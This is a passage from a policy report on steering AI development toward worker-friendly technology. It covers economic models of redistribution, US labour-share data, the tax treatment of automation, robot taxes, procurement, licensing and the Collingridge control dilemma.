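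|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 35% | 99.5 | 64.7 | 34.8 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |

The first cut of five points costs owners about $1.11 for each dollar that workers gain, and the next costs about $1.42. If taxes and benefits cost owners $1.20 per dollar, the government should make most of the first cut and use taxes and benefits for any further redistribution. A little steering reduces output only slightly because output barely changes near its maximum. The theory therefore supports a little steering in almost any country where redistribution is costly, but gives much weaker support to a lot of it.

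These figures overstate the benefits of steering because they hold the amount of capital fixed. The first cut reduces owners' income by 13 percent. If owners responded by investing less, workers would lose part of their gain.

Steering can still be worthwhile when redistribution is free, if the market would not choose the most productive technology. That happens when firms automate well-paid jobs in a way that leaves society worse off, as described earlier. Korinek and Stiglitz add the similar case of firms that choose less productive methods needing little special skill, so that workers are easy to replace and cannot bargain for more. Taxes and benefits do not bring back the lost output. They also cannot replace what people get from a job besides money, such as company, status and a sense of purpose. Employers in the model ignore these things, and the planner would give up some output to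 preserve them.

### Three properties of a worker-friendly innovation

Korinek and Stiglitz judge an innovation by how well it complements labour, how large a part labour plays in producing the goods concerned, and how well paid the affected workers are.

An innovation complements labour if it makes employers willing to pay more for workers. In slides on the model, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which allowed millions of people to earn money as drivers, with Waymo, which threatens their jobs. But making workers more productive does not always raise their pay. Where firms need people and machines in fairly fixed proportions, a tool that doubles each worker's output can lower wages, because each machine then needs fewer workers. Better machines raise wages in that case, because firms compete for people to run them. The 2021 draft calls fairly fixed proportions the more plausible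 case and concludes that a planner who wants higher wages should improve the machines. This conclusion fits awkwardly with Korinek's popular account, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, which recommends "intelligent assistants" that guide workers through difficult jobs.

Labour's share of production costs matters because demand for a product is partly demand for the people who make it. Wages are most of the cost of home care, so an innovation that expands the market for home care creates a lot of work, more than one that expands the market for electricity. In both cases, as with the electricians' cable strippers, the innovation creates work only if sales rise enough when the price falls.

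The affected workers' pay matters because a dollar is worth more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. This makes the test broader than Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of "pro-worker" technology. A tool that lets nursing assistants do some of a specialist's work might fail their definition, but Korinek and Stiglitz's planner could still favour it.

Ride-hailing shows how hard it is to apply these tests. Korinek's earlier memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, listed Uber and Lyft among the innovations that raise demand for labour. The 2021 draft suggests that they increased the supply of driving by more than the demand for it, and so reduced drivers' pay. Economists can change their minds about an app that has been in use for a decade, so an official judging an unfinished product has little chance of being certain.

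### Why the gains rise and then fall

As technology makes labour less valuable, workers become poorer and each dollar of wages matters more to them. Governments also have to redistribute more money, and each additional dollar becomes harder to deliver. Both changes make steering more attractive. But steering can also achieve less, because once machines can do nearly everything cheaply, even the most worker-friendly technology adds little to wages.

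An invented example shows how these forces combine. Suppose steering can always raise total wages by 10 percent, at owners' expense. When wages are 100 and a dollar is worth 20 cents more to workers than to owners, steering moves 10 from owners to workers, for a net gain of 2. If wages fall to 60 and the difference grows to 50 cents, steering moves 6 and the gain rises to 3. If wages fall further to 10 and the difference grows to 80 cents, steering moves only 1 and the gain drops to 0.8.

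Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that beyond some threshold the gains from steering decline and policy should shift toward redistribution. Any remaining steering should aim more at human well-being than at productivity. Where the threshold lies depends on how fast the cost of redistribution rises as transfers grow. No large industrial country has replaced most wages with transfers, so there is no direct evidence of how fast the cost would rise at that scale.

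A country can prepare without knowing where the threshold is. Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking proposes steering now, to gain time, while building new sources of income for later. One is a "Seed Universal Income", which would grow automatically with income from sources other than work. A full basic income would be a large commitment from the start. Korinek's memo cites an estimate that $10,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. However, that figure is the total amount the government would transfer, while the cost of redistribution in the model is only the part lost in the process.

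A better safety net may not remove the case for temporary steering. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, find that a temporary tax on new technology is still worthwhile when the government can also make benefits more generous, because the tax specifically helps the workers the technology disrupts. The tax may also discourage those workers from moving to other jobs, which is a reason to phase it out sooner.

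### Has labour begun to lose its value?

Acemoglu and colleagues are "skeptical that AGI is anywhere close to imminent". This premise matters because AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would probably carry the economy past the threshold if it were also cheap. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that software has to be nearly flawless to replace a worker, since nobody would tolerate a spreadsheet that invented numbers. Software that makes mistakes can still be useful for advising a worker, who can catch them. They therefore expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in most jobs.

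The premise looks weaker in December 2026 than it did when they published it in February. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Computers can test programs and check proofs, however, so mistakes in those fields are easy to catch. Mistakes in nursing or aircraft repair may come to light only when somebody gets hurt, so the argument from reliability is still strong there. But a government that assumes AGI is distant is now taking a risk. Research can take years to produce something people use, so if the threshold is close, a programme to steer research may take effect only after the economy has passed it.

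Data on incomes are less dramatic. Workers received 52.7 percent of the output of American non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of the income of the whole economy. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

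Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that workers received 66.2 percent of business income at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the fall to 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. A low share also doesn't show that a country is highly automated. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in 2020 labour received about 60 percent of output in North America and 43 percent in North Africa.

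The latest drop has been fast, at one percentage point in the two quarters to September 2026, and AI may have contributed. Output has been growing faster than hours worked. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) attributes this to greater efficiency, better allocation of workers, early effects of AI, or some combination, but the aggregate figures cannot separate these causes.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. Korinek argues in his memo that the level of wages is the main sign of whether labour is losing its value. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, so workers were still gaining, though slowly. The average could overstate their gains, because it rises when firms stop hiring low-paid juniors, even if nobody gets a raise.

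Firms seem to be growing without adding much labour. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not rise. These totals do not show which jobs firms left unfilled. For white-collar work, the most detailed evidence remains the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found weaker hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI but could not establish the cause.

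Real pay in the United States is still rising and workers receive about half of national income, so the economy is probably still below the threshold, in the range where the gains from steering are growing. But these figures cover the recent past, and policymakers would get little warning from them if cheap and reliable automation spread quickly.

### What the model leaves out

The planner in the model knows how every innovation will affect every group's pay. Officials would have to guess, and a bad guess could lead them to the wrong choice. In the example of the two innovations, if a dollar of wages counts as much as 1.5 dollars of profit, B is the better choice only if it raises wages by more than 4. An official who chooses B expecting a rise of 6 has chosen the wrong innovation if wages rise by only 3. Redistribution requires less foresight, because a tax office needs to know only what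 people have already earned.

Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their policies will be harder to apply to more fundamental innovations. They suggest that inventors may be able to predict effects that officials cannot, and that governments could commit in advance to taxes or subsidies that take effect once the results are clear. But if a subsidy depends on an inventor's forecast, the inventor has good reason to make it optimistic.

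The model also leaves out lobbying. Owners are 12 better off under A than under B, so they could spend almost 12 persuading the government to choose A and still gain. A company that sells B can lobby in the other direction, for a rule that only its own product satisfies. Owners can also lobby against redistribution, and a transfer of 10 after A gives them a strong reason to.

The model also leaves out competition. A single representative firm, which earns no profit, stands for all businesses, so it has no rivals to shut out and no market position to defend. In a real market, a rule that favours B might drive out small producers and let the remaining ones raise prices, and workers would then lose some of their wage gains to those higher prices. A general tax on profits can also do damage, but it does not decide which firms may sell.

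## Tools that change what gets invented

Governments can steer technology only if inventors change their plans when prices, customers or laws change. Patent records show that inventors do, sometimes strongly. Favouring technology that complements workers is harder, because governments have no direct measure of whether a product makes workers more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals. One is to tax labour and machines more evenly. Four concern public spending: the state's purchases in health care and education, AI experts in government, research grants, and prize contests. Another is to increase competition among developers. The last three would change the law on workers' say in how employers use AI, rights over the work used to train AI systems, and occupational licences.

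### Fuel prices, wages and patents

Fuel prices differ widely between countries, so carmakers face different prices depending on where they sell. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, estimated the fuel price each firm faced in its markets and compared it with the patents the firm later filed. When that price rose by 10 percent, firms filed roughly 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and roughly 6 percent fewer on conventional engines. Firms with many engine patents tended to keep working on engines, which is the path dependence that Acemoglu and colleagues suspect in AI.

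In *Automating Labor*, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues used a similar method to study wages. When low-skilled wages rose 10 percent in the countries where a machinery maker sold its products, the firm filed at least 20 percent more automation patents. When high-skilled wages rose, it tended to file fewer, presumably because automated machines need skilled people to run them. After Germany's labour reforms of 2003 to 2005 made workers cheaper to employ, automation patents fell among the firms most dependent on German customers, relative to other firms.

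The theory of rents took the arrival of new machines as given, and these patents help to fill that gap. Developers do notice what employers pay for labour. One awkward consequence is that a higher minimum wage may encourage the invention of machines that replace the people it is meant to help, while a wage subsidy or a payroll tax cut should do the opposite. (Labour rules that make staff costlier may act like a wage rise, and French patents offer some evidence of this.)

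However, a single country has limited influence because inventors also sell abroad. Suppose the United States makes up 40 percent of a machinery maker's market, and a tax cut makes low-skilled labour 5 percent cheaper there. On average across the firm's markets, that labour becomes only 2 percent cheaper, and the firm files about 4 percent fewer automation patents.

Clean energy is easier to target than AI that complements workers, because emissions can be measured. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so a fuel tax is almost exactly a tax on emissions, and inventors are free to find any way of reducing them. There is no comparable measure for AI, because the same product can assist one firm's staff and replace another's, and its effect on pay may take years to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that it is "challenging to target human-complementary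 work in the abstract", which is why they turn to particular sectors such as health care.

### Why a costlier machine can be cheaper for the firm

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates effective tax rates, which combine many taxes. The rate on labour is the share of what an employer pays that does not reach the worker. The estimate is 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software is the share of the investment's return that does not reach investors. It fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after a 2017 tax reform.

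About half of the fall up to the mid-2010s came from more generous depreciation allowances. Normally a firm deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, as the machine wears out. From 2002 Congress let firms deduct much of the cost in the first year, and the 2017 reform let them deduct all of it. An earlier deduction is worth more because the firm can use the tax saving sooner.

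That allowance had shrunk to 40 percent by 2025, when a new tax law restored it in full and made it permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the law cut the rate on corporations' equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* estimates that the average rate on new investment falls by 6 percentage points for corporations and 8 for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves. Both sets of estimates use different models from the one used in 2020, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its exact size.

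A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a firm's choice. A worker would do a certain job for $32,000 a year after tax. A machine that could do the same job costs $200,000 and loses 15 percent of its value each year, and its investors require a 4 percent return after tax. Using the machine for a year therefore costs $30,000 in depreciation and $8,000 in returns to investors. The total of $38,000 is $6,000 more than the worker would accept.

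At the rates of the 2010s, the employer must pay 32,000 ÷ (1 − 0.255), or $42,953, for the worker to keep $32,000. The machine must earn 8,000 ÷ (1 − 0.10), or $8,889, for investors to keep $8,000, and with wear it costs $38,889. The same sums for other tax rates give these results:

| | Tax on labour | Tax on the machine's return | Worker costs the firm | Machine costs the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
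| No taxes | 0% | 0% | $32,000 | $38,000 |
| 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | $42,953 | $38,889 |
| After the 2025 law | 25.5% | 3.3% | $42,953 | $38,273 |
| Equal rates | 20% | 20% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Best rates in the 2020 model | 18.22% | 26.65% | $39,129 | $40,907 |

In the 2010s, the firm saved $4,064 a year by choosing a machine that used $6,000 more in resources than a worker would have. The firm came out ahead because the government collected $889 from the machine instead of the $10,953 it would have collected from the job.

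In this example, the equal rates that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose only bring the two level. A tax on labour applies to everything the employer pays, while the tax on the machine applies only to the investors' return, not to the $30,000 of wear. For the same reason, the 2025 law made little difference to this choice. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the overall cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

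### How strong is the case for changing the tax code?

In the 2020 model, moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the best rates would raise employment by about 4 percent. The gain in welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because people would have less free time. In the model, payroll tax cuts also create jobs at a lower cost than tax cuts for machines. The tax cuts for equipment and software between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the Treasury about $163,000 per job, while a payroll tax cut of the same total size would have cost about $46,000.

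These results depend on how much less people would save and invest if the government taxed capital more heavily. The paper assumes that a 10 percent fall in the share of the return that investors keep would reduce the supply of capital by 6.5 percent. Eric Zwick, one of the paper's two published commentators, pointed to estimates about ten times as large or more. Robert Hall suggested that if capital is extremely responsive, the best tax on it is about 10 percent instead of 27. Acemoglu replied that such extreme models do not fit the evidence, but he acknowledged great uncertainty about how responsive capital is. The finding that American taxes favour machines over workers is more secure than any figure for the ideal rates.

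There is also evidence that cheaper machines can create jobs. Zwick cited research by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato on the depreciation allowances, which found that the counties that gained most from them had 2 percent more employment than those that gained little, with no change in wages. Some of those jobs may have come at the expense of other counties. Zwick also cited a study by Tuzel and Zhang, in which firms that bought more equipment because of such allowances hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones. In that study, the allowances seem to have changed who got jobs more than they reduced jobs overall.

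Think tanks that favour lower business taxes reject the proposal outright. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) said that heavier taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that the 2020 paper ignores what cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them. The paper does allow displaced workers to take on other tasks, but it assumes that the last machines firms adopt save very little. The objection is sound if those machines save a lot.

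Governments must also fund a payroll tax cut, and automation will make that harder. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the European Union, where most governments also tax labour more than capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent but widens the budget deficit by nearly one percentage point of GDP, because income shifts to lightly taxed capital while public services grow with demand. The gap between the two tax rates therefore strains public budgets even if it doesn't affect what gets invented.

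### Robot taxes

A robot tax charges firms specifically for automating. In the 2020 model, if a government cannot set the best general taxes, the best automation tax is between 10 and 13 percent, depending on which other taxes can change. At the lower rate, a firm would automate a task only if this cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. The machine in the table cuts costs by 9.5 percent at the tax rates of the 2010s, so it would narrowly miss that threshold, but firms would still adopt a machine that halved the cost. The tax would raise employment by 1.1 percent and lower output by 0.1 percent.

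Economists who want a robot tax to reduce inequality tend to propose lower or temporary rates. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, put the best rate between 1 and 3.7 percent. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), the tax helps routine workers who are too far into their careers to change occupation. It falls to zero as they retire, because young people can choose their occupation knowing what machines can do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, would tax AI only once office workers and other "cognitive" workers begin to consider manual jobs.

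A newer argument concerns lost customers. A firm that lays people off saves their wages, but they then spend less, and most of the lost sales belong to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) sets the tax equal to the part of this loss that falls on rivals:

tax per automated task = ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

Here ℓ is the total loss of demand and N is the number of firms. If automating a task costs an industry of 20 firms $10,000 in sales, the firm that automates it loses $500 and should pay a tax of $9,500. The argument requires that the savings from automation do not come back as spending by the firm's owners or by customers who now pay lower prices. If they do, the loss of demand and the right tax are both smaller.

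South Korea has tested something close to a robot tax. In 2018 it cut firms' tax credit for buying automation equipment, from 7 to 3 percent for large firms according to ITIF (2026). Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation investment then fell sharply in industries where the change affected many firms. This is good evidence that taxes can change what firms buy, but it does not show that anyone invented different machines. Robot makers sell worldwide, so a smaller credit in one country gives them little reason to redesign their products.

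The worst practical problem is deciding what to tax. Lawrence Katz, the other commentator on the 2020 paper, doubted that tax officials could tell which investments displace workers, even within a narrow category such as software. He also expected firms to relabel their purchases. Zwick noted that the depreciation allowances had already created a consulting industry, with its own professional society and code of ethics, that reclassifies parts of buildings as short-lived equipment.

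Katz gave the example of driverless long-distance lorries. A tax authority might conclude that these lorries replace drivers and save little, and tax them. But the lorries might make long journeys so cheap that farmers and craft producers could sell in distant cities, which would create work for local drivers and warehouses. Firms that compete with foreign producers pose a similar problem, because a company that does not automate may lose its customers and all its jobs.

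Some advocates would tax AI use, which avoids the need to classify machines. *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, arguing that authorities can audit them and that the risk to innovation is low. But a token tax would discourage helpful uses, such as a mechanic asking an AI system for advice, as well as harmful ones. It could also fall more heavily on an assistant that gives long explanations than on software that does the job without explanation.

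Recent American proposals to tax AI mostly aim to raise money or limit pressure on the electricity grid. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and a tax on data centres' electricity use that Virginia's lawmakers approved. Neither measure would do much to change the direction of AI. A data centre, for example, uses electricity whether its models assist mechanics or replace them. But Faivre and Cen say taxes have an advantage over other regulation, since even small firms already know how to file them and can often comply without hiring specialists.

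### Research money and prizes

During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, electronics, medicines and other military needs. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found a lasting shift in American patenting toward the technologies the office had funded. The places that received the money became centres of innovation and were still ahead in the 1970s. This is among the strongest evidence that public money can change the direction of research.

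The wartime government knew what it wanted, though, and could test whether a radar set detected aircraft. It also bought the finished product, and many of the country's best scientists worked for it. In American AI research, by contrast, industry hired close to 70 percent of new PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues think the roughly $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference. That is plausible for neglected subjects, such as how to design AI that improves a person's judgement instead of replacing it, but much less plausible for the industry's main products. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said at the paper's launch that government could not do the steering alone and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities.

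Prize contests would let the government reward a result without choosing the method or the firm. A contest might reward the tool that most improves trainee electricians' ability to find faults. Acemoglu and colleagues point to China, where the state subsidises many competing firms and lets most of them fail, but they doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States. Prizes tend to suit firms that can afford to work for months without pay, so a start-up may need a grant to enter.

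### What the state buys

Government purchases may be a stronger tool than grants because they create a market. Governments fund 92 percent of American school spending, as well as the large share of health spending described earlier. A subsidy created in 1996 for internet connections helped put wireless internet in 95 percent of public school classrooms by 2021.

Acemoglu and colleagues want public agencies to set goals for AI that supports teachers and medical staff, and then to buy tools that meet them. Agencies would need people who can judge how good a tool is without relying on the sales presentation, and the proposed team of AI experts in government is meant to provide that expertise. A school district without such experts will probably buy from a supplier it has heard of.

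The 2009 law subsidizing electronic health records, which preceded their near-universal adoption, shows what can go right and wrong. To receive the payments, which began in 2011, hospitals and doctors had to use certified systems in ways the government specified, such as entering prescriptions electronically.

Many hospitals would have adopted the records anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared hospitals that could get the money with others, such as psychiatric hospitals, that could not. After the payments began, annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the rest. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) found a smaller effect, using a looser definition of adoption and looking only at independent hospitals. They estimated that 77 percent of these hospitals had adopted records by 2011, that 67 percent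 would have done so without the payments, and that the policy brought adoption forward by about two years. Because most of the money went to hospitals that would have bought systems anyway, each additional adoption cost about $48 million.

Electronic records were worse for medical staff than one would guess from the adoption figures. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors at work and found that for every hour they spent with patients, they spent nearly two on electronic records and other desk work. Many did another hour or two at home in the evening. The study had no comparison group using paper, and doctors had paperwork before computers, so one cannot blame the records for all of it. But a tool meant to support skilled people took up much of their time.

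The government rewarded hospitals for installing systems and recording information, so sellers had every reason to build products that met those requirements. It did not pay for saving nurses time. A programme to buy pro-worker AI could fail in the same way if it rewarded the number of classrooms with an "AI assistant". It would have a better chance if it measured how teachers spent their day before and after the AI was introduced.

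The policy rapidly changed which technology hospitals used, but it did little to keep the market open, and a few sellers now dominate. At the end of 2024, according to the research firm KLAS, Epic supplied about 42 percent of American acute-care hospitals and Oracle Health about 23 percent. The subsidy probably contributed, because hospitals had to buy certified systems quickly and established sellers had them ready. Other causes include hospital mergers and the advantage of using the same system as neighbouring hospitals if different systems exchange records badly. In 2016 Congress banned sellers from deliberately obstructing such exchange, several years after most hospitals had chosen a supplier.

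### Can strict rules provoke invention?

In 1995 the business economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can make firms more innovative and sometimes more profitable. They said pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that must reduce it may find savings it had overlooked. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

There is some evidence that environmental rules prompt firms to innovate. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that American industries whose compliance costs rose later spent more on research, though they did not file more patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the European Union's carbon market, which makes large polluters hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The market increased low-carbon patenting by regulated firms by as much as 10 percent, without reducing other patenting. Evidence that rules leave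 firms richer is much more mixed. One reason to doubt it is that firms already have reason to look for savings that are large and easy to find.

For AI, the hypothesis suggests that a strict rule could draw research toward tools that work well with people, if the rule required a demanding result and left the method open. The carbon market works this way, because a power station can choose how to cut its emissions. A rule that required "a human in the loop" would instead set a method, and a developer could comply by adding a button that an employee presses with little thought.

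### Competition among developers

Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter checks on mergers and on predatory pricing, which is selling at a loss to drive out a rival. Mergers can affect which products get developed. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that drug companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had acquired if it overlapped with one of their own. They estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their sample served to eliminate a future competitor.

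An AI company that earns its money from automation might likewise buy a promising training tool and neglect it. But many investors back start-ups hoping to sell them to a large company, so a general ban on such purchases would also reduce funding for new tools. Antitrust can also make invention easier without blocking any merger. A 1956 settlement, for example, required the Bell telephone company to license its patents free of charge. Of the nine proposals, antitrust is the most certain to affect who competes, but it is among the least certain to help workers, since new rivals may automate more cheaply than the old firms did.

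### Workers' voice and training data

Unions and other workers' organisations could influence AI through bargaining, lobbying and safety rules. In 2023, after a long strike, American screenwriters won an agreement that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and obliges studios to tell them when material they are given was produced by AI. The agreement governs the use of AI but does not limit what developers can build.

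Giving workers more say in a company does not necessarily reduce its use of machines. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines a German law under which employees chose a third of a company's supervisory board. Companies covered by the law had more capital per worker than similar companies that were exempt, and they outsourced less. Workers with a seat on the board may welcome equipment that improves their jobs. The study does not show what kind of equipment the companies bought, so it supports giving workers a say but does not establish that this steers technology.

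Companies train AI on books, pictures and articles without paying for them, and increasingly on recordings of their own employees at work. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to asking someone to train an apprentice who will take the job, and want the law to give people more control over such uses. If developers had to pay for this data, building AI that imitates experts would be more expensive, and fewer developers might try it.

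The payments would probably be small for most people. Faivre and Cen note that Meta's Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens. If a developer paid $1 billion for that much text, the author of a 100,000-word book, which is about 130,000 tokens, would receive around $9. A company with billions of dollars could afford the bill more easily than a start-up. The rule would also make tools that Acemoglu and colleagues like more expensive to build. Their imaginary AMT Assistant, which helps trained aircraft mechanics, learns from a vast collection of cases handled by experienced mechanics. A right to payment for training data can be justified as fair to the people who produced it, but it is a poor way to distinguish tools that assist workers from tools that replace them.

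### Who may use the tool

Occupational licences affect invention by limiting who can buy a product. If a state requires nurse practitioners to work under a doctor's supervision, a developer has less reason to build a diagnostic assistant for nurses who work alone. Such scope-of-practice rules, which set what each profession may do, differ widely between American states. Acemoglu and colleagues would loosen them, and suggest that public insurance programmes could also set payments for care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

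Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and doctors earned more. Tighter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent. The researchers found no sign that tighter rules reduced infant deaths or malpractice insurance costs, although both are crude measures of the quality of a check-up.

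Licences may still protect some patients. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, compared nurse practitioners with doctors in 44 emergency departments for American military veterans, where a patient's arrival time largely determined who treated them. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse. But the two groups overlapped so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

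An AI tool that narrowed the difference would strengthen the case for letting nurse practitioners do more, and a state could test this before changing its rules for everyone. Unlike most of the other proposals, looser licensing does not depend on predicting which technology will be worker-friendly. It lets more people use whatever tools appear and makes it easier for them to compete. Doctors would bear some of the losses, and they are well organised to resist the change.

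## Acting before a technology's effects are known

Most policies for steering technology depend on a forecast of what it will do to workers, and forecasts are least reliable while a technology is new. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a technology early on but don't know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they know what is wrong with it, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used them, but nobody could foresee the smog or the dependence on oil. Those harms are now obvious, but whole cities depend on cars.

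### Keeping mistakes cheap

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and wanted societies to prefer technologies that are "corrigible", meaning that people can spot a mistake quickly and undo it at little cost. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he found in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A country with many small power stations can reverse a decision more easily than one with a few huge ones, though the huge ones may produce cheaper electricity.

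Keeping a technology corrigible takes resources, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy's more modest advice is to keep at least some easily corrected options among the alternatives under development. He also points out that few technologies are entirely new. The effects of electric cars were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908. Similarly, officials can probably predict the effects of software that reads X-rays better than those of an AI agent that can attempt any office job.

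AI's effects on work are still among the harder things to predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have had more trouble managing risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and risks that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI's effect on jobs fits both descriptions.

### The case for restraint

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals. A shipper knows which cargo vessels are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A central office cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let firms respond to changes they know little about. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less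 of it without knowing why.

A hospital manager may know that one ward loses an hour a day to paperwork, and whether the hospital would use the saved hour to care for patients or to cut a post, but an official choosing which nursing software to subsidise does not. Hayek allowed, however, that experts may be the best judges of scientific questions, so his argument is weaker against a regulator who checks whether a diagnostic tool is accurate. Prices also leave out harms to outsiders, such as pollution. Where officials can identify such a harm, Hayek's reasoning favours a tax, like the fuel taxes discussed earlier, over a detailed rule.

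In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies, products and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why. His main reason is that societies learn by trial and error, so a policy built around worst cases also prevents the experience that would show whether the fears were justified. He accepts precaution where harm is probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, such as restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. With a new technology, however, people often don't know whether harm is probable or irreversible, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

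In March 2026 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, made similar arguments against pro-worker AI policy in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy*. It recalls that people expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but that the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. It also repeats Gans's question about which market failure a pro-worker policy is supposed to correct.

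The history of the cash machine is a good argument against taxing it to protect tellers. It is a less reliable guide to what happens if governments do nothing, because teller jobs later declined as customers moved to online banking. AEI also predicts that AI will raise productivity if it is a powerful general-purpose technology, and that higher wages "will eventually follow", although it considers forecasts about technology and wages too uncertain for governments to act on. Its recommendations of training, competition and stronger safety nets depend less on any one forecast, because they would help in many different futures.

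### What waiting is worth

The argument for acting early is strongest when people cannot undo a mistake. Suppose a country is considering using an AI tutor in all its schools for two five-year periods. The tutor would bring benefits worth $10 billion per period, but there is a 20 percent chance that pupils who use it never learn to study alone, which would cost $40 billion per period. The expected value of using it is therefore 10 − 0.2 × 40, or $2 billion per period. Researchers will know by the end of the first period whether the tutor is harmful, even if schools don't use it.

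If schools can drop the tutor later, they should adopt it now. They gain $2 billion on average in the first period. In the second, they have an 80 percent chance of keeping a good tutor and otherwise drop it, for an average gain of $8 billion. Adopting now therefore yields $10 billion on average, compared with $8 billion from waiting for the results.

Now suppose schools cannot drop the tutor, because by then they have dismissed teachers and rewritten their courses around it. Adopting now is worth $2 billion in each period, or $4 billion in total, while waiting is still worth $8 billion. The country gives up $2 billion in the first period by waiting, but avoids a 20 percent chance of a $30 billion net loss in the second. Avoiding that risk is worth $6 billion.

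### When a better technology should spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may at some point turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Their main results depend on these assumptions:

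- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability. Software that writes better also writes better disinformation.
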